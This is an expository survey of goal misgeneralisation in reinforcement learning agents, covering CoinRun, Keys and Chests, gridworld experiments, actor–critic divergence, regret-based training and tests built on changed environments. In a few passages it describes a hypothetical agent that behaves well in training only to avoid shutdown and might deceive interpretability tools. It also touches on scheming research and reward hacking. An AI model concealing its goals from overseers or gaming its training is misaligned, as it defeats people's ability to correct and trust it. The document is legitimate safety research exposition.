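# Goal misgeneralisation and hidden objectives in reinforcement learning agents, and the case for explaining their strategies

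## Intended goals, learned goals and what an explanation is meant to add

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent's actions earn a numerical score (the reward), and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it earns more. An agent can earn a high reward and still pursue something other than the intended goal, which is what its designers wanted from it. Its learned goal is the one that best describes what it competently pursues. The two can differ for a long time without anyone noticing, since an agent with the wrong goal may behave perfectly in every situation that training contains. Researchers try to explain trained agents partly so that a designer or an outside judge can know which goal an agent has learned before it acts on that goal somewhere new.

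In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player steers through a maze, eating pills and keeping away from ghosts. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) shows an agent that has a fast path to a pill in the top right corner but does not take it. There is a ghost in the maze, so the agent may be avoiding it, or it may never have learned to recognise the shortest path. A viewer cannot tell which from the detour or the score. The difference matters once the ghost is gone, because an agent that avoids ghosts will then take the fast path, while one that does not recognise the path will keep making detours.

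### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually model a game like this as a Markov decision process. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) describes this model in five parts: the game's possible states, the agent's available actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For Huber and colleagues' agents, the state is the last four screen frames in grey, and the five actions are moving in one of four directions or doing nothing. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training searches for a policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

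The value of a state is that expected sum, counted from the state onwards. An action has a value too, and under the best policy it obeys the equation

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, b)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions b. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best that can follow. Suppose a pill earns 50 points, the fast path takes 5 steps, the detour takes 15, and γ is 0.95. In an empty maze the fast path is worth 50 × 0.95⁵, about 38.7, and the detour about 23.2. Now put a ghost on the fast path that catches Pac-Man with probability p before he reaches the pill. The fast path is worth (1 − p) × 38.7, and the detour becomes the better choice once p passes 0.4. Nothing in this sum pays the agent for avoiding ghosts. An agent whose only reward is pills can learn to avoid them anyway,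 so knowing the reward function would not tell the viewer what the detour means.

An ordinary trained agent does not redo this calculation as it plays. Training has built the results into its policy, which favours some actions over others but contains no record of why. Part of Sequeira and Gervasio's case for explanation is that somebody else has to identify the goals such an agent is pursuing, because it cannot do so itself.

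Many training methods split the learner into an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value function. Training pushes the actor towards actions that lead to states the critic rates highly, but once training ends, only the actor chooses moves. Inspecting the critic to find an agent's goal can therefore mislead, because the two parts can learn different goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found this in a platform game called CoinRun, as reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

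### Four things to keep apart

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know in advance. During training, a partner bot often visits them in the right order, so following it works. When the researchers swapped in a partner that takes a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner too and accumulated negative reward, even though its past reward was among its inputs. It still steered skilfully around obstacles.

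The same agent also showed capability failure, in which an agent loses competence in a new situation and pursues no coherent goal. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Competently following the wrong partner looks better but earns a large negative reward, whereas doing nothing or moving at random in this world usually earns 0 or 1.

In reward misspecification, the reward function itself rewards behaviour the designers do not want. For example, a designer who wants a high Pac-Man score might reason that a living Pac-Man keeps eating, and so give the agent a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. Huber and colleagues trained an agent on that reward for a different purpose. It survived about 6,490 steps per game on average, against 708 for an agent trained on the game's own score, but collected only 944 points against 2,036. The reward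 would have been a mistake for the hypothetical designer. The agent, which they named the fear-ghost agent, was doing what it was rewarded for, so its avoidance of ghosts is not a case of goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues offer a quick way to tell the two problems apart, which is to check how the misbehaving agent scores on the training reward. It scores well under reward misspecification and badly under goal misgeneralisation.

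That check requires knowing what the reward would have been in the situation where the failure occurs, which is often unknown. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues first read this as possible goal misgeneralisation, guessing that training had contained few harmful questions and so "give an informative answer" had fitted the ratings as well as the intended goal did. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the reward may have favoured such advice. One of the model's makers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together, because designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the agent may then generalise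 badly from it.

Mesa-optimisation concerns what happens inside the network. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is itself an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Their example of a wrong objective is a maze in which every door happens to be red during training, so that "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. A network that plans routes and ranks them by whether they end at something red would be a mesa-optimiser with the wrong objective. A network that had only learned a habit of turning towards red might run to the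 same red objects in a maze with blue doors. Both networks would show goal misgeneralisation, but only the one that plans would be a mesa-optimiser.

Older papers use other terms for many of these ideas. Hubinger and colleagues wrote of inner alignment (matching the mesa-optimiser's objective to the training objective) and outer alignment (matching the training objective to what people want). They called the goal a system appears to pursue its "behavioral objective", and noted that a system's capabilities might generalise while its objective does not. Two months later, Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019) split robustness into capability and alignment. Hubinger's 2020 post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* called the general property objective robustness and kept "inner alignment" for mesa-optimisers alone. Some readers were unconvinced, including one who expected performance to rise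 smoothly with computing power and data, with no clear divide between robust capabilities and robust objectives. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 workshop abstract by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, still reported "objective robustness failures". In the full 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues switched to "goal misgeneralization", a term Rohin Shah had proposed, partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification. Shah's paper then extended the definition to all learning systems and required that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, since otherwise the failure is one of capability.

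### What "goal" and "fear" claim about a network

Huber and colleagues write that the detouring Pac-Man agent is afraid of the ghost. This is useful if it only describes behaviour, because "keeps away from ghosts, even when that takes longer" predicts the agent's moves in a great many states and is far shorter than a list of those states. Nobody has offered evidence that the agent feels fear. Shah and colleagues also use "goal" to describe behaviour. They call behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well, and they do not require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire to reach it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it.

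*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a system either as a device, by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by the function it optimises. It then applies Bayes' rule to the system's behaviour to calculate which description is more probable. Langosco and colleagues used this method in a small grid world. After they moved the target, one policy always walked to the square where the target had been in training, and the method gave it a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. Another policy had memorised a route and moved at random when it started anywhere else, and its probability of being an agent was 0.07. The calculation therefore distinguished a wrong goal from lost competence, but only in a world small enough to try every square as a possible goal, and it quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

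*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better a goal predicts an agent's behaviour than random guessing does. It considers policies that pursue the goal with varying competence but are otherwise as random as possible, and scores the one that best fits the behaviour. A mouse that goes left or right and reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time gets 0.19, one that always reaches it gets 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and one that moves at random gets 0. Another test made a task easier by widening the target region. As the region widened, the perfectly trained agent scored lower and lower for the actual reward but stayed high for a narrower goal, reaching the nearest part of the region. So even when nothing has gone wrong, the best short description of what an agent pursues need not be its reward function.

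However, it is too easy to find a goal that fits a system's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a bottle cap perfectly fulfils the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and on MacDermott and colleagues' measure any policy without randomness is maximally directed at its own actions. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that when a mouse runs to the cheese in a maze, its goal could be that piece, any cheese, food in general or an end to hunger, since its behaviour in one maze fits all of these. They conclude that goal-directedness is a measure of how well an observer's model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming by AI systems with the attempts to teach apes language, and asks researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions and avoid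 mentalistic words that their evidence does not support. For example, a single detour is not enough evidence to call an agent "afraid".

Defenders of goal talk can answer that a goal description is justified when it predicts behaviour in situations that nobody used to arrive at it. For example, "avoids the ghost" and "does not recognise the path" make different predictions about the same maze without the ghost. Huber and colleagues show that altered maze, and the agent takes the fast path there. MacDermott and colleagues suggest more generally that a true goal should still predict behaviour when circumstances change, while a spurious one works only in the circumstances it was fitted to, though they leave the test to future work. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using goal measures as practical heuristics, provided researchers state their assumptions and keep to settings where these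 hold. The mouse's many possible goals are also less of a problem on this view. Researchers don't need to distinguish between two goals that call for the same actions in every situation the agent will ever meet, and if the goals call for different actions in some situation, researchers can test the agent there.

A harder problem is that behaviour depends on what an agent recognises as well as what it pursues. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that with animals we can usually assume the goal (food, flight, mating) and work out the belief from the action. With a language model we are often unsure of both, and many combinations of belief and goal predict the same actions. The Pac-Man puzzle is an example, because one reading changes what the agent pursues and the other changes what it recognises. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness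 in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that the gap between an agent's internal model of the world and the actual world strictly limits what anyone can infer about its goals from behaviour. This is a reason to want evidence from inside the network too.

### The argument for looking beyond the score

The case for explaining agents rests on an argument that researchers often leave implicit. It runs as follows.

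1. The reward function fixes the learned goal only indirectly.
2. A score in training cannot separate goals that call for the same behaviour there.
3. Deployment will bring situations in which those goals call for different behaviour.
4. So anyone who needs to know the learned goal must examine something besides the training score.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about how training works. Training keeps whatever policy scores well. When several policies would score well, Shah and colleagues say that the outcome depends on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and on inductive biases, which are the tendencies of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others. Experiments that move the rewarded object or change its appearance after training test this premise directly.

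Premise 2 is almost a logical truth. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training state, they earn the same reward there, so more scoring on those states cannot distinguish them. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward gives a formally different goal but changes no choices. The ambiguity is a problem when two goals lead to the same actions in the situations seen so far but different actions in others.

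It is much less certain how often premise 3 holds. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the Covid-19 pandemic, that has learned to book restaurants when the intended goal was to arrange meetings wherever its user prefers. Many features of the world always stay fixed during training, and some will change afterwards. But Shah and colleagues admit that they built many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. I would treat this as the main point of disagreement, except that the stakes can justify checking for even a rare failure.

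 Where a failure would be costly, even a low frequency is reason enough to check.

The conclusion requires evidence besides the score, and an explanation is only one possible source. Another is testing the agent in changed environments, which doesn't require examining the network, but the tester has to think of the right change. Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical system that pursues an undesired goal but behaves in training exactly as a well-meaning one would, because it knows that its operators may shut it down if it acts badly. Such a system could behave just as well in any test it recognised. They suggest examining the computation itself to select models that produce good outputs for good reasons, but add that training might then yield a model that also deceives the tools used to examine it.

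An explanation can do better than a test only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what drives the agent's decisions, and a person can identify the agent's goal from it. Neither condition follows from the three premises. Measurements of faithfulness provide evidence about the first condition, and studies that ask people to name the goal after seeing an explanation provide evidence about the second.

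Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision. Examples are the altered Pac-Man maze and a saliency map, which is an image marking the parts of the input that most affect a decision. A global explanation accounts for the whole policy, for instance by selecting informative moments from play or by using a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network. A goal belongs to the whole policy, so a local explanation provides only part of the evidence for it. The altered maze shows that this ghost affected this turn. Concluding that the agent avoids ghosts in general requires testing more mazes, including some where the agent has to give up a lot to avoid the ghost.

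Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that researchers apply them to a finished agent that was not designed to be readable. The alternative is to build the explanation into the agent. Reward decomposition, for example, tracks each source of reward separately so that people can see which sources favoured an action, but designers have to set up the agent and its reward function for this from the start. Someone who receives a finished agent from another company can therefore use only post-hoc methods. Huber and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether saliency maps, a prominent family of these methods, faithfully represent an agent's internal reasoning.

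## How a wrong goal is learned without showing in training

Langosco and colleagues found an actor and a critic with different goals in CoinRun, a platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. In that version, a program generates each level, with the character at the far left, a single coin at the far right and obstacles between them. Collecting the coin brings the only reward, which is correct if the designers want the agent to get coins. But in every level, the agent makes the same moves to get the coin as it would to reach the right-hand end.

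Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the hazards skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They had learned a proxy goal, meaning one that earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere.

An agent's score in new levels can understate how completely it has failed to learn the intended goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A crude program they wrote, which switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, collected it in 55.50 per cent. The gap of 3.63 points plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level they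 show, the agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues checked the same point by making the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before. A test score should therefore be compared with what an agent indifferent to the intended goal would collect by accident.

A little variety in where the coin appeared during training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, their agents went for it far more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to pursue coins anywhere. Language models can learn a similar proxy. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes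 a model that trained on questions whose correct answer was always "A" and came to pursue the answer's position.

### Two conditions, and which proxies win

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions and simply fails in a new situation. Second, a proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but much less, or not at all, in the new situation.

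Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost every real task requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. CoinRun also shows that variety can build skill without determining which goal the agent learns. Its 100,000 training levels differed in their layouts and hazards, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

Under the two conditions, an agent can learn either the intended goal or a wrong one, depending on inductive biases. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases often to favour a proxy because it is easier to learn. A proxy may rely on simpler features. For example, "right" is the same direction in every level, whereas an agent has to recognise a coin and work out where it is. A proxy may also be denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often and so has more chances to learn what leads to it. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution,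 which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced people who care more about food and love.

Their Keys and Chests experiment illustrates density. An agent moves through a maze with keys and locked chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful and chests were easy to find. An agent that hunted for keys and opened chests along the way therefore scored well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although the delay lowered its discounted reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach keys it already held, which were shown in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

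*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a feature's prominence more directly. In its "Cheese on a Dish" mazes, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, which lies on a dish in most training mazes. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and one or more marking the dish. When a single grid marked the dish, even ordinary training was fairly unlikely to produce agents that sought the dish. Adding copies of the dish grid made this much more likely. The copies contained no new information, so the change must have come from how easily the network could pick up the dish.

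An agent can also keep relying on a proxy despite evidence against it in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the agents did better in fully randomised mazes, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This result is less encouraging than the one with coins in the rightmost fifth of a CoinRun level, and together they suggest that there is no common rule for how much variety is enough. The order of training stages may also matter. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this question across more than 100 training pipelines.

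### The yellow gem and the red line

In Langosco and colleagues' other maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a different place each time, so it could not rely on location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. When the line did not block the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102). This is goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted lines, but training gave the agent no way to learn whether colour or shape mattered.

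Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that it is too simple to say the agent prefers colour to shape. They first noticed a flaw in the original set-up, where the game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent. This made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a smaller maze with cleaner objects, which cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes and let them train more than 1,000 agents.

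The first 100 of these agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. This happened because an agent receives each image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid, and both methods earn the same reward. An agent that relies on the green grid will find a green line and a yellow gem but will have trouble finding a red line.

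Removing the background textures made this clearer. The agents then split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between those two lines explained 56 per cent of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. The colour grid therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the behaviour. For example, one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem.

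These results limit what anyone can conclude from studying a single agent. In a further run of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that a finding about one trained model may not hold after retraining with a different seed. They also acknowledge that their maze may have been too simple for agents to learn any meaningful idea of shape.

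### Longer episodes and growing skill

In these experiments the researchers moved or changed the objects, but Shah and colleagues found a wrong goal just by letting an agent run for longer than it had in training. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a monster that runs into a shielded agent is destroyed along with the shield. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, then ran it for 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields makes sense. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after that, which makes further shields useless, but this agent kept collecting them when it could have been collecting apples.

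The agent trained on 25-step episodes had the information it needed to learn the right goal, since it sometimes earned points for eating apples and never earned any for a shield. But an agent that always prefers shields loses few points while monsters are around, so training did little to correct that preference. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. The 25-step agent's behaviour fell somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters", so a learned goal can be more or less wrong.

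In Tree Gridworld, the agent's own improvement created the new situation. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. Under Shah and colleagues' formula, the chance of a new tree appearing is about 0.29 when nine of ten trees remain, 0.09 when one remains, and one in a million when none do. An unskilled agent rarely chops a tree down, so the world stays full of trees and chopping faster always earns more points. At this stage, the agent would improve in the same way whether its goal was to chop as fast as possible or to chop sustainably. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared the trees in most copies of the world and earned almost nothing for a long period before it learned restraint. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never came back. An evaluation early in training would have missed the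 problem, because the agent was not yet skilled enough to cause it.

A wrong goal can arise even without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknown letters. Each example included requests for the letters' values before the answer. When they prompted Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it generated a question asking for the value of 6.

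### Different goals in the actor and the critic

The CoinRun results also leave it unclear which wrong goal the agent learned. In training, the coin always lay beside a wall at the end of the level, so an agent that ignores coins might be heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues studied the critic and the actor separately and got a different answer for each.

The researchers compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which parts of the image most affected the estimate, and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did.

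To test the actor, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, whereas an actor that shared the critic's goal should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In a typical run, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor had learned "move right" and the critic had learned "move to the wall", but neither had learned "move to the coin".

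The two parts shared the layers of the network that process the image, so they learned different goals from the same visual features. Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive biases. Plausibly, it arose because the parts had different jobs. The critic had to predict reward, and in training a nearby wall predicted it well. The actor had to choose moves, and moving right was nearly always a good choice. In training, each level ended at the coin, so the agent never had to decide what to do beyond the wall.

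Anyone who relied on the critic to explain the agent would have wrongly predicted every time that it would stay at the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue a wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value of every state.

### A formal definition and its limits

Describing these agents as competent but misdirected still relies on an observer's judgement. Langosco and colleagues replace that judgement with a calculation, using the distinction between agents and devices that Orseau and colleagues proposed. It starts from a trajectory τ, which is a record of what the system did. The first step is to list the reward functions R that the system might be pursuing and give each a prior probability η(R). The probability of the trajectory, supposing that the system is an agent, is then

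p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η(R)

where the sum runs over all the reward functions. The second step does the same for every candidate device d:

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η(d)

A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if, in the new environment, it earns low reward and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). Its most probable goals are the reward functions for which the prior multiplied by the probability of the trajectory under that reward function is largest.

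For their 20 by 20 grid world, the researchers assumed that an agent takes the best step towards its goal except when it moves at random, and they averaged over every possible fraction of random moves. A device could respond only to the kind of cell in front of it. In the results below, a smaller number in the middle columns means the description fits the behaviour better.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
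|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation: goes to the old position after the target moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: moves at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: reaches the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misgeneralising and robust policies both count as agents, so only the reward separates them.

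However, Langosco and colleagues scripted all four behaviours instead of taking them from trained networks, so the experiment confirms that the definition gives the right answer when the answer is already known. Applying it to CoinRun would be much harder, because it would need a sensible prior over everything an agent might pursue on a screen full of objects. The researchers mention training a new agent on every candidate reward and comparing its behaviour, but they call this intractable. They also note that systems made up of several agents do not fit naturally into the scheme.

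The definition also does not specify how low the reward must be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer two reference points that could help. The baseline value is what the designer would get if nobody deployed the agent, and performance below it is detrimental. The orthogonal value is what the designer would get from a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and it is typically far lower. They measure how catastrophic an outcome is by how far it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. The CoinRun agent is not detrimental by this standard, since nobody would collect the coin without it. Shah and colleagues' agent that followed the wrong partner between coloured spheres is detrimental, because it would have earned more by standing still.

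### Average reward and worst-case regret

Training may include a few situations that would expose a wrong goal and still fail to correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why with a theory about distinguishing environments, which are situations where two candidate goals call for different behaviour. Their argument uses regret, the shortfall between what a policy earns and what the best possible policy would earn in the same level. For a policy π in a level θ, the regret is

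G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return and the maximum runs over all policies π′.

Suppose a mouse is trained in 1,000 mazes, earning 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The cheese is in the corner in 995 mazes and elsewhere in the other five. One policy always finds the cheese. A second always runs to the corner and stays there. A third looks for the cheese wherever it is, but fails 0.8 per cent of the time in any maze. After training, the policies are run in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner 90 per cent of the time.

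| Policy | Average return in training | Largest regret in any maze | Average return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cheese-seeker | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Corner-runner | 0.995 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Clumsy cheese-seeker | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.992 |

The corner-runner has a higher average return than the clumsy cheese-seeker and is only 0.005 short of perfect. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so a method that stops within 0.01 of the best average could produce any of the three policies. But the corner-runner's worst-case regret is as high as possible, because in five mazes it earns nothing where it could have earned 1. A method that gets within 0.01 of the smallest possible worst-case regret would therefore rule it out.

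Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both points in general. Suppose training gets within some tolerance of the best average return. If the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than that tolerance, some policy counts as nearly optimal in training but fully pursues the proxy after deployment. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often, because it does not model inductive biases. Their second theorem concerns minimax expected regret, an objective that minimises the largest expected regret. Any policy within a given tolerance of that objective is also within the same tolerance of the best return, whatever mix of levels it later meets. This is because a policy's average regret in deployment cannot exceed its worst-case regret, and a policy that can see which level it is in could in principle have no regret anywhere.

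Training for the best worst-case return would work less well. An adversary that minimises return can choose mazes in which walls block off the cheese. Every policy gets zero return in these mazes, so the agent learns nothing from them. When the researchers tried this, such mazes made up about 80 per cent of the adversary's stored mazes in most runs. An adversary that selects for high regret tends not to keep unsolvable mazes, because their regret is zero.

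In practice the adversary is a program that estimates the agent's regret on many levels, stores those with the highest estimates and trains the agent on them. The researchers compared this with the usual method of sampling levels at random from a fixed mix, using three kinds of maze and varying the share of distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner and their own version of Keys and Chests, random sampling produced agents with the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 per cent. In Cheese on a Dish, a share of 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods avoided the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner at 1 per cent. The strongest method, which also edits stored levels and computes the best possible return exactly, did well in all three kinds of maze even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

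In Cheese on a Dish, longer training with random sampling eventually overcame the wrong goal when 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. With smaller shares, random sampling did less to overcome it in 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

The strongest method needed the best possible return, which designers usually don't know. The realistic alternative estimates it from the highest score the agent has achieved in that level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, where agents rarely reach a high score by chance in levels with few chests. The estimate then misses the regret that matters, and the level-editing method did worse than random sampling. The adversaries also did poorly when distinguishing levels were very rare, and when there were none, they could succeed only if their edits could create some. Even agents that did well overall sometimes had blind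 spots, positions in the maze where they failed to go to the cheese.

The guarantee weakens when the agent cannot tell which level it is in, since two levels that look the same may require opposite actions, and no policy can then avoid regret in both. It also assumes that designers can train the agent on distinguishing levels and that the reward is reliable there, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. If the reward for a rare level is wrong, the adversary will select that level whenever the agent does what the designers want, and will train it to do something else. Finally, the guarantee covers only the levels that the designers' system can produce. If the developers of Shah and colleagues' imaginary scheduling assistant had not included a pandemic among those levels, the adversary could not have selected one.

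## Listing rival goals and separating them by changed environments

A tester can also use distinguishing environments on a finished agent. They list the goals the agent might have learned, build a situation that separates them, run the agent there many times, and compare its behaviour with what they would expect under each goal. Langosco and colleagues did this when they made CoinRun's end wall permeable.

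Even many runs reveal little about an agent's preference without a baseline. Ramanauskas and Şimşek took agents that had learned to reach a yellow line and put them in mazes containing the line and an invisible object. The agents stepped on the invisible object first about 20 per cent of the time because it lay on their way. So an agent that reaches one object first in 80 per cent of episodes may have as strong a preference as this test can show. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also had to remove dead ends from their mazes, since one object could otherwise block the only route to the other.

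### A worked example with Pac-Man

Suppose that in every training maze the pills lie on the right and the ghosts start on the left. An agent that moves right may have learned to collect pills or to avoid ghosts. To allow for mistakes, assume that an agent with either goal goes the way its goal favours 90 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two goals after an observation:

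P(pills | move) / P(ghosts | move) = [P(pills) / P(ghosts)] × [P(move | pills) / P(move | ghosts)]

Say the tester starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of "collect pills", because the reward was for pills. A move to the right in training has a probability of 0.9 under both goals, so the likelihood ratio is 1. After a thousand such episodes, the odds are still 3 to 1.

The tester then builds a maze with the pills on the right, a ghost locked in a closed chamber beside them, and nothing on the left. The ghost cannot catch Pac-Man, so a pill collector should still go right with probability 0.9, while a ghost avoider should do so with probability 0.1. If the agent goes left, the odds shift by a factor of 9, from 3 to 1 for "collect pills" to 3 to 1 for "avoid ghosts". The same result in a second such maze raises the odds for "avoid ghosts" to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent.

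The ghost is kept in a chamber because a pill collector also avoids a ghost that is likely to catch it. If the ghost were free, an agent with either goal might move left. Removing the ghost would also help separate the goals, but less well, because a ghost avoider would then have no reason to prefer either side. A move to the right would favour "collect pills" by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, so it would take four such mazes to match one with a chamber.

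The list of candidates should also include the possibility that the agent has no coherent goal. Suppose the agent goes left in five chamber mazes and right in five. An agent that moves at random would be about 165 times more likely to produce this record than an agent with either goal. A tester who listed only the two goals would still conclude that the agent probably collects pills, because the factors of 9 cancel and the odds return to 3 to 1. This is why Orseau and colleagues compare goals with mechanical descriptions of a system as well as with one another.

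### How much changed environments can reveal in principle

Inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and behaviour in one environment generally fits infinitely many reward functions. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of an agent that takes the shortest path to square x in a grid. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is rewarding too, but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever this doesn't lengthen its route. Moving the walls can separate these explanations. In one altered grid, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which suggests that y is rewarding and gives an idea of how the two rewards compare.

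If the tester can rearrange the environment freely, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In one experiment, the tester can pair off all the states and have the agent choose between the two in each pair. Each experiment eliminates half the candidates, so finding the best of 1,000 states takes about ten experiments. The tester then offers the agent a choice between each of the other states and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the agent switches.

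Real testers have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a 10 by 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, their best estimate was still off by more than 5 on some square. They proved that a tester with a limited choice of environments can do nearly as well as possible by always picking the environment guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) later found that two suitably different environments are typically enough to identify the reward up to an added constant.

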